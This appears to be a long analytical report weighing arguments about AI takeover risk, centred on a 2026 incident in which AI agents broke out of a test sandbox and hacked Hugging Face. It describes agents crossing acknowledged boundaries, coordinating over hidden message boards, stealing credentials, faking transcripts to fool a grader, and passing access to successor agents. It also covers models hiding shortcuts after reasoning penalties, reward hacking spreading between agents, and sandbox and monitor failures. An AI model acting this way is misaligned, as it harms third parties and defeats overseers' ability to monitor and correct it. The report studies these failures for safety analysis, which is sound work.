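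Even full automation of AI research might not cause runaway progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI would soon automate the research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence. Researchers need expensive chips to test their ideas, so if a laboratory gained ten thousand researchers but no extra chips, the main effect would be longer waits to run experiments. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up rules out the strictest version of this objection, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

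### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest sceptical account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades and with people in control. They accept that models are improving but argue that forecasters move too easily from what a model can do in a test to what organisations use it for, and from there to how much power it has.

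Test results can mislead because tests leave out much of the job. A model that passes the bar exam can answer exam questions, but lawyers spend much of their time on work that no exam covers. Turning a capable model into a reliable product takes further time, and organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it.

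Of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments, the one about power bears most directly on takeover. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people became powerful through tools and institutions rather than larger brains, and that people who use AI will become more powerful too. A superhuman AI planner might therefore face opponents with very good AI tools, and it would have little power unless somebody gave it access to money, machines or staff. They expect organisations to grant that access gradually, after a system has proved itself on less important work.

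Kapoor and Narayanan extended the argument in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most or all mental work, and they argued that crossing such a threshold would not have sudden effects. They also worked on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which tested 14 models and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. When METR published its November results, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

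The spies who used Claude in 2025 had to check its claims, and most of the problems Mythos Preview reported in curl were false alarms. Many practitioners will recognise such errors from their daily work, which gives them good reason to doubt that the same technology is about to outwit them. But daily use mainly teaches people how reliable current tools are, and it is a weaker guide to tools two or three years away, especially if people remember the failures of a model that has since been replaced.

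### How the sceptics' forecasts have fared

The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside the AI companies. The typical OpenAI researcher made limited use of coding agents at the start of 2026 but was using more than $600 worth a day by mid-August. This change did not need approval from outside organizations such as hospitals or factories. Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent a dangerous system from emerging in a company's own research department, though it would limit what the system could reach at first.

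Organisations also don't always wait for proof before they grant access. Utilities left industrial controllers open to the internet, and companies give agents an employee's full permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how a careful organisation would behave, but many organisations in the security cases of 2026 weren't careful.

Forecasts that AI would be slow to gain particular abilities have often been wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters' average estimate was 2.3%, and the experts' was 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

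People who follow AI closely have also underestimated it. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

They have also overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in August 2025 that he had taken seriously the arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant eight-hour horizons by then. Progress turned out to be only somewhat faster than usual. Cotra's forecasts are harder to judge. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure of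 27 hours is close to her January guess, although the newer tasks are harder and the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Most of these errors concern what AI can do, but Narayanan and Kapoor's main forecast is about how quickly AI will change the world. They expect this to take decades, so a year and a half of events can't confirm or refute it. Their view would be hard to defend if AI companies automated their own research, and products outside those companies then improved much faster than customers could plan for.

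### Expert forecasts

Recent forecasts from well-informed people differ by more than twenty years.

| Who | When asked or published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April and May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, assuming it happens this century |
| The institute's superforecasters | April and May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, on the same assumption |
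| Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would choose them over the best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |

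The national security respondents gave a median of 2032 for human-level AI, which falls between the two groups' forecasts. The institute's results are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports Hassabis's view, and Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports Legg's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave their view in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

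Part of the difference comes from the milestones. The institute's panel had to date the moment when AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the answer depends on the occupation where that happens last. Carlsmith's argument needs AI that excels at work that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. A system that surpassed people at all three but was a poor family therapist could meet his definition decades before it met the institute's. The milestone that Lifland and colleagues use leaves out some of the skills that bring power, since a superb AI researcher might still be bad at persuading people or running a secret operation.

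The forecasters also had different information and interests. The panel answered before METR's work at Anthropic, and members of the institute's earlier panel had badly underestimated AI's ability at mathematics. Hassabis and Legg have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but their company benefits when people expect a lot from AI. Legg's forecast isn't a response to recent commercial success, though, since he was already naming 2028 as a likely date in about 2011. Lifland and colleagues relied heavily on METR's report, so their forecast is not independent of METR's findings.

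This evidence makes it reasonable to plan for AI systems doing much of their developers' research within a few years. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems will be able to outplan organisations that guard against them equally soon, because models have improved most on work where they can check the answer and nobody is trying to stop them.

### Whether a late date would make takeover safe to ignore

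Carlsmith's 5% estimate did not assume that powerful AI would arrive soon. It used a 65% chance that systems capable of takeover would become feasible by 2070, which is compatible with the panel's median of 2050. Someone who accepts the panel's date but rejects his conclusion must disagree with one of his later premises.

A median forecast also leaves a 50% chance that such systems will arrive earlier. Suppose a government official's best guess is 2050, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2035. If the necessary research and treaties would take fifteen years, the official can't wait until the date looks close. A hospital security manager with the same beliefs and a one-year budget could reasonably do nothing about takeover.

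Security practitioners are already preparing for large quantum computers that could break much of the encryption protecting the internet, although their arrival date is uncertain and may be distant. NIST asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, before anyone had built such a computer. It started early because organisations take many years to replace encryption, and because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once they have a computer that can break the encryption.

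The comparison only partly supports the alignment researchers' case. Mathematicians had known since 1994 exactly how a quantum computer would break the old encryption, so cryptographers could design a replacement and test it against that attack. Nobody can describe a future AI system so precisely. Researchers who wrote about superhuman AI in 2010 did not foresee that the leading systems would be language models, and work done now on the systems of 2050 could become just as dated. If superhuman AI arrives late, basic research and protections that are useful anyway would therefore be a better choice now than expensive defences built for a particular kind of AI.

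An early arrival would change priorities differently. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a treaty or a new theory of alignment will probably come too late, and organisations will have to rely mostly on measures they can adopt within months. Many of those, such as restricting what agents can access and monitoring what they do, are already on the practitioners' list.

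## Whether an AI system needs hostile goals to be a threat

Security staff usually plan against attackers with a motive, such as a ransomware gang that wants money or a spy who wants secrets. These motives help defenders guess whom attackers will target, how hard they will try and when they will give up. The NIST guide treats these adversaries separately from errors and breakdowns.

An AI agent fits neither category well. It has no use for money, but unlike a flood or a faulty disk, it may look for another way in when someone blocks the first. "Intent" can mean ill will towards a victim, or only that a system steers towards some result and changes its approach when blocked. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may describe a system as having goals when that is the best way to predict what it will do. On his view, we can say a chess program wants to protect its queen, even though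 it has no ill will towards the other player.

Defences mostly have to deal with an attacker's ability to adapt to them. A checksum, for example, fails against a forger because the forger adapts to it, regardless of how the forger feels about the recipient. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI showed a great deal of this adaptability against a real company, and people have since disagreed about what to call it.

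### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other was an unreleased research model that, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had trained to be highly persistent. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

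The agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they expected to find material related to the test. No person directed them. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions over roughly four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, according to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

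The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to part of the company's infrastructure. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test, and Hugging Face found no changes to the models and datasets it offers the public. The agents mostly took things that might help them with such a test, but a criminal with the same access could have held the company to ransom.

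OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one contracted from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, study about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that the models write out before they act. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, found a way to leave each other messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

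Both companies had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn how the test's grader worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and inferred from it that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag by the wrong route.

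OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks, so the attack was unnecessary even as a way of cheating.

The figures on motive are rough. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in getting credentials or infrastructure that the group could share. GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the attack, sorted the agents into these overlapping categories, and the researchers had no time to check its work closely.

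### Obedient, rogue or badly guarded

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue" for OpenAI's model. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, though he added that it had cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant that the model had acted far outside what OpenAI intended, not that it had developed malicious goals. He said that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

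The two men agree that the model had no malice. They differ over what OpenAI had asked for, and evidence that came out a month later favours Hobbhahn. OpenAI instructed agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for carrying on.

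A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried.

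In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier explains the incident by comparing AI models to genies, which grant a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did, including his food and his daughter. Schneier argues that people can never state a goal completely in ordinary language, so if OpenAI forbids stealing the answers next time, a model may find another shortcut that nobody thought to forbid. He also doubts that the problem can be confined to a few American laboratories, since their products are rivaled by Kimi K3, a free model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can run without guardrails.

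The genie argument explains well how a system without hostile goals can do serious damage. But Schneier also wrote that the model stole because it "didn't understand the difference" between stealing an answer and working one out, and the transcripts make this hard to believe. A developer can correct a misunderstanding with clearer instructions, but these may not stop an agent that already describes an action as forbidden and takes it anyway.

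Instructions still seem to matter a lot. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and even a low rate can leave some agents misbehaving when many are running. If one agent in twenty misbehaved without those protections, about ten out of 20,000 would still misbehave after a hundredfold reduction.

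Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta before co-founding the company Abundant Security, thought OpenAI's testing had been "totally normal", but that models were now capable enough for a failed test to spill over into other people's systems. He expected the incident to be remembered as "an inflection point in AI safety". Practitioners often dismiss warnings that come without logs, and this time the victim had thousands of recorded actions. However, the logs record an elaborate attempt to cheat, and a security officer could find them alarming without thinking a takeover more likely.

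Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some people suspected this summer's incidents in general were publicity stunts. Schneier accused OpenAI of turning a major security failure into a "PR opportunity", and one of his readers guessed that the company had secured the test badly and then presented the failure favorably.

OpenAI is very unlikely to have staged the attack, because a company planning a stunt would hardly let the victim announce it first and call in the FBI. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it did not know which model the attacker had used and had reported the matter to law enforcement. According to The Decoder, it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July and found a possible connection the next day.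 According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the connection only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Even given this sequence of events, OpenAI may still have used the incident to promote itself afterwards. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the "unprecedented" incident had involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", which acknowledged the incident but also advertised those capabilities.

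The charge of negligence has better support. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought the agents had not been well sandboxed or monitored. Khlaaf told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that an environment connected to a service for downloading software was never truly sealed. OpenAI's own account is more damaging. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and on 27 June staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and decided not to stop it.

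Negligence explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. If a nurse steals drugs from a cabinet the hospital left unlocked, the hospital has been careless, but it still has to find out why the nurse stole them.

### Other agents that attacked real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted others to check their own tests. Tarre (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* later described another case, from January 2026, and reported that Anthropic was most concerned about the recklessness of Claude Mythos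 5.

In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to trick a real person into running it, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*.

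These cases probably had different causes, though they look similar in a victim's logs. Anthropic's models had been told that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, so they had some reason to treat a real company as a fictional target. One of them stopped after concluding that it had strayed into an unrelated cloud account, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access but did not specify what they must not do there. The behavior of OpenAI's agents is the hardest to excuse because many of them noted the boundary before they crossed it.

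The incident rates also differ, at about 0.004% of the runs Anthropic reviewed and about 8% of the institute's. The institute ran one open-ended exercise with a live connection, while Anthropic searched a large, varied archive for cases where a connection had been left open by mistake. Because of this difference, the rates don't show that the same models behaved worse in the institute's runs.

### How training teaches models to cheat

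OpenAI blames the July attack mainly on reward gaming, which researchers usually call reward hacking. A model that games a reward gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. If the grader misses a cheat during reinforcement learning, training makes the model more likely to cheat again.

OpenAI found examples of agents cheating when it searched its training records. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, got into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received full reward. Another had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator rights and changed it. The review found that this general kind of cheating increased during the training that contributed to the research model.

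Impossible tasks made the problem worse. No OpenAI model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these probably can't be solved. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. Persistence is a selling point in an agent, but in these runs it led agents that couldn't succeed honestly to keep looking for ways to cheat.

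The same thing could happen in the hospital. Suppose managers score the appointments agent on the share of patients who get a booking within two weeks. In a month with no free slots, an agent trained never to give up might book patients into a clinic that doesn't exist. The agent would score well, and the false bookings would be discovered only when patients arrived for their appointments.

Some form of cheating appears to be common. The Next Web notes that every leading model the AI Security Institute tested for cheating cheated. A greater worry is that attempts to stop cheating may teach models to hide it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it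 took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

This can happen without anyone wanting a secretive model. Training penalised the model for writing about shortcuts, so it wrote about them less. Google cites the episode as a reason for not penalising what models write in their reasoning. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. A model can evidently game its grading without sabotaging the monitoring, at least under the conditions Google tested.

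Agents also pick up cheating from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid reported 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

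Something similar seems to have happened in July. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. The agents clearly influenced each other, since they assigned each other work and passed on stolen credentials. We can't tell from the records how many would have joined without that influence, because most of the agents ran on the same model and had similar tasks and the same reasons to cheat. Vaid's experiments make it more plausible that many would not have joined. They also suggest that a company could test a model alone, find that it almost never cheats, and be badly wrong about how a thousand copies would behave together.

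### From cheating to seeking power

An agent that cheats on a test is very different from one that wants lasting power over people. To become the second kind, it would have to seek means that are useful beyond the task, keep them after the task ended, and resist people who tried to take them away. The July records contain a good deal of evidence about the first behavior and much less about the other two.

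The agents did collect general-purpose resources, such as internet access, other people's passwords and administrator rights, and shared them widely, often without a clear idea of how a particular item would help. One hoped that breaking into Hugging Face would "help broader ecosystem", by which it meant the other agents. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, on a small scale.

The agents showed little interest in their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments likely to crash their runs or ruin their scores, because the results would help the others cheat. Most of these volunteers had little working time left or believed the grader would fail them anyway. But one that still had a very large budget hesitated, came under pressure from the others, and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score would probably have refused, so the simplest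 account of reward gaming, in which each copy pursues its own score, doesn't quite fit.

Several kinds of evidence could help to tell a narrow shortcut from a lasting aim.

| What to look for | Narrow shortcut | Lasting aim | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens when a route no longer helps with the task | The agent drops it | The agent keeps the access for later | One leading agent seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when it found no link to its own task, though its run ended soon afterwards |
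| Effect of changing the task or instructions | Large | Small | Large, in OpenAI's preliminary tests |
| Whom the agent deceives | Mostly the grader | Anyone who might correct it | Mostly the automated grader, with a few misleading messages aimed at Hugging Face |
| Response to losing access | It stops, or looks for another way to finish the task | It tries to regain control for its own sake | Some agents waited or told the others that their access had gone |

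On most of these points, the July agents look more like determined cheats than like systems pursuing a takeover. OpenAI similarly described its models as "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal". The agents also showed poor judgment that one would not expect from a skilled strategist, spending days and enormous computing power trying to defeat a check that did not exist.

Agents worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and at least 96 of the transcripts contained faked results. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. In their reasoning, the agents nearly always targeted the automated grader, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, stresses that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But people can't read a thousand transcripts of this length,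 so the investigators had to hand most of the reading to AI. If people supervise agents through automated monitors, an agent that has learned to fool the monitor also fools the people, whether or not it meant to.

A system with a lasting aim might also behave well until it had a good chance of success, as Carlsmith suggested, so the absence of open power-seeking doesn't prove that a system has no such aim. The July agents, at least, don't seem to have been hiding a larger plan, since they wrote openly about their cheating and deception. That openness is useful evidence only while it lasts, and Google's accident shows one way developers could lose it.

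The distinction between a shortcut and a lasting aim is less comforting than it sounds, because the effort in this incident outlasted the agents that began it. The agent that founded the main message board passed its notes to a successor with the same task and more time. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model, in a separate test, found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. No single agent needed a plan that lasted more than a few days, and a defender who shut down all the original agents would still have had to find what they left behind.

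The other is that agents' tasks are getting longer. An agent with two days to pass a test has little use for a stolen password afterward. An agent told to raise a company's market share over five years could use the password, a hidden server and a friendly regulator throughout, with the same habit of taking shortcuts and no new goal. This is the best argument for taking what happened in July seriously as evidence about takeover, but it assumes that agents trained and supervised for such long work would keep the habit. Vaid found that cheating carried over to new tasks, which supports that assumption a little but falls far short of showing that a model would pursue a single aim through years of different jobs.

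Practitioners reasonably reply that companies notice when agents cheat at valuable work, because the work doesn't get done, and have a strong incentive to fix it. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward gaming it has observed. But a company can only fix the cheating it notices, and OpenAI found some of the training examples above only when it went back and searched for them after the attack.

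### Why malice was never part of the argument

When practitioners say that AI has no malice, alignment researchers tend to agree. Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess, and Bostrom's is an agent whose only goal is to make sure it has 32 paperclips. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that an AI that neither loves nor hates people could still use their atoms for something else. In all three examples, people get hurt because they are in the way or have something useful.

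Hugging Face was in the way in this sense. The agents showed no sign of aiming to harm the company, and would presumably have left it alone if they had expected to find the grader's code elsewhere. OpenAI's remark about a narrow testing goal is reassuring to someone who feared a robot rebellion, but to alignment researchers it describes the mechanism they have been warning about for almost twenty years, though in this case the goal was small and the company recovered.

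Security practitioners and alignment researchers still disagree about how large a threat this mechanism poses. In July, AI agents knowingly crossed a boundary, worked together and harmed a third party without having hostile goals. A security practitioner can accept this and treat it as a new kind of insider threat, to be handled with tighter permissions and better monitoring. The argument for takeover also requires a system to have lasting aims that conflict with human control across a wide range of situations, and to pursue them competently against people trying to stop it. The July agents lasted a few days and misjudged their own grader.

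The attacker's motives made little difference to the people defending Hugging Face, who closed the flaws, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines before anyone knew that no criminal was behind the attack. Motive matters more for deterring later attacks. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the main US computer crime law, and compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that spread out of control and led to his conviction. The threat of prison may make OpenAI's managers more careful, but it can't deter an agent. Strong security may not deter one either. Many thieves who meet it move on to an easier target, but that is no use to an agent whose task depends on something in one particular system.

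## Whether defences, warnings and recovery would prevent a takeover

If deterrence doesn't work on an AI agent, people have to contain it, notice when it gets out and repair what it damages. The takeover argument requires all three to fail permanently. Carlsmith put the chance of that at 40%, assuming misaligned systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage. Many practitioners would put it far lower, because they have spent their careers cleaning up after failed defences and have seen most victims recover.

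### Layers and separation

Security teams rarely rely on a single barrier. A hospital might filter incoming email, limit what each account can open, watch its network for odd behaviour and keep backups elsewhere, so an intruder who gets past the filter still faces the other defences. Practitioners call this layered defence. If each of three layers stopped nine attempts in ten, and the layers failed independently, one attempt in a thousand would get through all three.

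A large number of attempts weakens that protection. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were in contact with each other in July 2026. If 1,200 agents each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would succeed. A weakness that the layers share is even worse. If a stolen administrator password opened all three layers in one attempt in fifty, about 21 attempts in a thousand would succeed.

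In July, OpenAI's defences failed one after another. Booth reported that the agents found an unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with approved software, used it to break into other OpenAI systems and reached the internet from there. Monitoring might have caught them, but a member of OpenAI's staff said that the company did not, by default, monitor models undergoing evaluation. Hugging Face, which had its own staff and systems, raised the alarm first. This suggests that a barrier run by a separate organisation adds more protection than an extra one run by the same team. That advantage would shrink if all these organisations came to rely on the same few AI models to monitor their networks.

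Physical separation can be stronger than any software barrier. Khlaaf worked on high-risk systems, such as those inside nuclear power plants, before auditing security at dozens of technology companies. Plant engineers often put an "air gap" around such systems, physically disconnecting them from the internet. A sandbox usually isolates software using only more software, and Khlaaf told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". She said nuclear engineers' idea of safety is "so different from what big tech considers safe".

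Nuclear engineers also work within established limits on acceptable risk. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace such limits to Cold War risk analyses and point out that governments have not yet agreed on any for AI. Until they do, each company largely decides for itself how secure a test environment has to be.

Khlaaf's comparison partly supports the practitioners' confidence, because an old and well-understood method might have prevented the July attack. OpenAI could have loaded the software its agents needed in advance and then cut the connection, though this would have been less convenient. But the comparison also shows that companies may not adopt a good defence they need, even when it has existed for decades.

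Air gaps don't suit most AI products. A reactor's control system can work without the internet, but a hospital's AI agent is useful because it can reach records and send letters. Air gaps also sometimes fail. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection, probably after somebody carried it in on a portable drive.

Khlaaf has a low opinion of sandboxes but does not fear extinction. According to the AI Now Institute, where she works, she distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" in a November 2026 interview.

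### Power, chips and the off switch

AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligent system would recognise this and try to preserve humanity, which it would need as much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen. They also thought robots were improving too slowly to replace the necessary workers soon. This is a good argument against early extinction but a weaker one against takeover, because a system that needs workers can still have power over them, as kings did over the farmers and soldiers they depended on.

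An AI system's dependence on people protects them only if they can exploit it, for instance by cutting the power. They could easily do this at a single data centre if they knew it was the right one. If copies ran on rented machines in several countries, people would first have to find them, then agree to shut down equipment that also kept hospital records and processed payments. They might hesitate for days over a threat they weren't sure was real.

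An AI system might also persuade people to build power plants or deploy weapons for it. Richards and colleagues accept this possibility and suggest teaching people to resist manipulation, much as companies train staff to recognise fraudulent emails. Email fraud still causes large losses despite many years of such training.

### Recovery and the rule to assume a breach

The practitioners' best evidence is their record of recovery. In 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped tens of thousands of computers at the shipping company Maersk, including almost every copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the office offline, and Maersk used that copy to rebuild its systems. Hugging Face recovered from the July attack much more easily, and some water utilities kept operating that month by running their equipment by hand.

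In each case the victim had something the attack had not reached, such as a backup or a manual valve, and had help from suppliers, police and specialists whose own computers still worked. A system that took over humanity would have to overcome most of those helpers too, so past recoveries are weak evidence about what would happen after a takeover. They do show how much such a system would have to overcome, because the helpers are numerous and independently run.

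Many security teams "assume breach", which means they design a network as if an attacker were already inside. They adopted this principle because determined attackers kept getting through defences that had looked sound. Trusting a sandbox to hold a model that hacks better than the people who built it would be inconsistent with this principle.

People close to the AI companies don't trust containment either. A member of OpenAI's staff told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before, and that it was "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". The day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, it revealed that it had shut down another model's internal deployment after the model escaped its sandbox. In April, Anthropic disclosed that a Mythos model had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered when the model emailed one of its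 researchers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, which campaigns for the US to prepare for human-level AI, thinks people should be ready for even the best containment to be inadequate.

Security teams that assume a breach will happen still plan to contain it, by limiting what an intruder can reach and keeping records that will expose it. An AI system trying to escape a sandbox needs only one opening. To take over, it would then have to get through a long series of steps without people detecting and stopping it, and defenders might need to succeed at only one of them. The rule that an attacker needs only one opening is therefore a good reason to expect escapes, but not a takeover. How long defenders keep their advantage depends partly on whether they can still understand what they are monitoring, or have handed the monitoring to AI too.

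### Whether weaker machines would give warning

Defenders could improve with practice if dangerous AI arrived gradually. Schneier takes this argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected merely annoying machines to come first, then "the really grumpy machines", then machines somewhat less intelligent and belligerent than the truly dangerous ones. Each generation would cause trouble that people could survive and learn from. Computer security developed roughly this way. After the Morris worm, the US government funded the first computer emergency response team.

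Alignment researchers reply that an AI system could behave well until it was able to take over, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". A model with different aims from those its developers wanted could pass every test because it had worked out that they would retrain it if it misbehaved. Developers couldn't use the tests to distinguish it from a model with the intended aims unless they gave it an opportunity to take over that it believed was real.

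As that model became more capable, its behaviour might improve, since it would get better at judging when people would catch it. Its developers would probably take this as progress. They would first see clear evidence of a problem when the model no longer expected them to be able to stop it, and what they had learned from models that were easier to catch might not help.

Someone who agrees with Brooks can answer that concealment should also arrive gradually. Models that hide their aims badly should appear before models that hide them well, and people would catch some of the early ones. This seems right, but the gap might be short. Developers might also shorten it by mistake, since training that penalises visible misbehaviour can teach a model to make it less visible, as Google's accident showed. The treacherous turn also depends on the doubtful assumption that the model has a lasting aim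 worth waiting for. The agents of July 2026 showed little sign of one.

The incidents of 2026 mostly fit Brooks's prediction. Systems with poor judgment caused limited harm, left thousands of records behind and prompted other companies to search their own archives. But some of the July agents doctored their transcripts to fool a grader, so they had one of the abilities a treacherous turn requires. An agent that successfully concealed its aims would not appear in these records, so the incidents show that some warnings come early but not that all will.

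People were also slow to notice, as most of Anthropic's first victims had been. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists Google's announcement on 18 September that Gemini models had hacked three companies in May. If models kept improving at the pace METR reported in November, the length of the tasks they could complete would have roughly doubled in those four months. The warning reached the public when the models involved were already out of date.

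### What companies have to report

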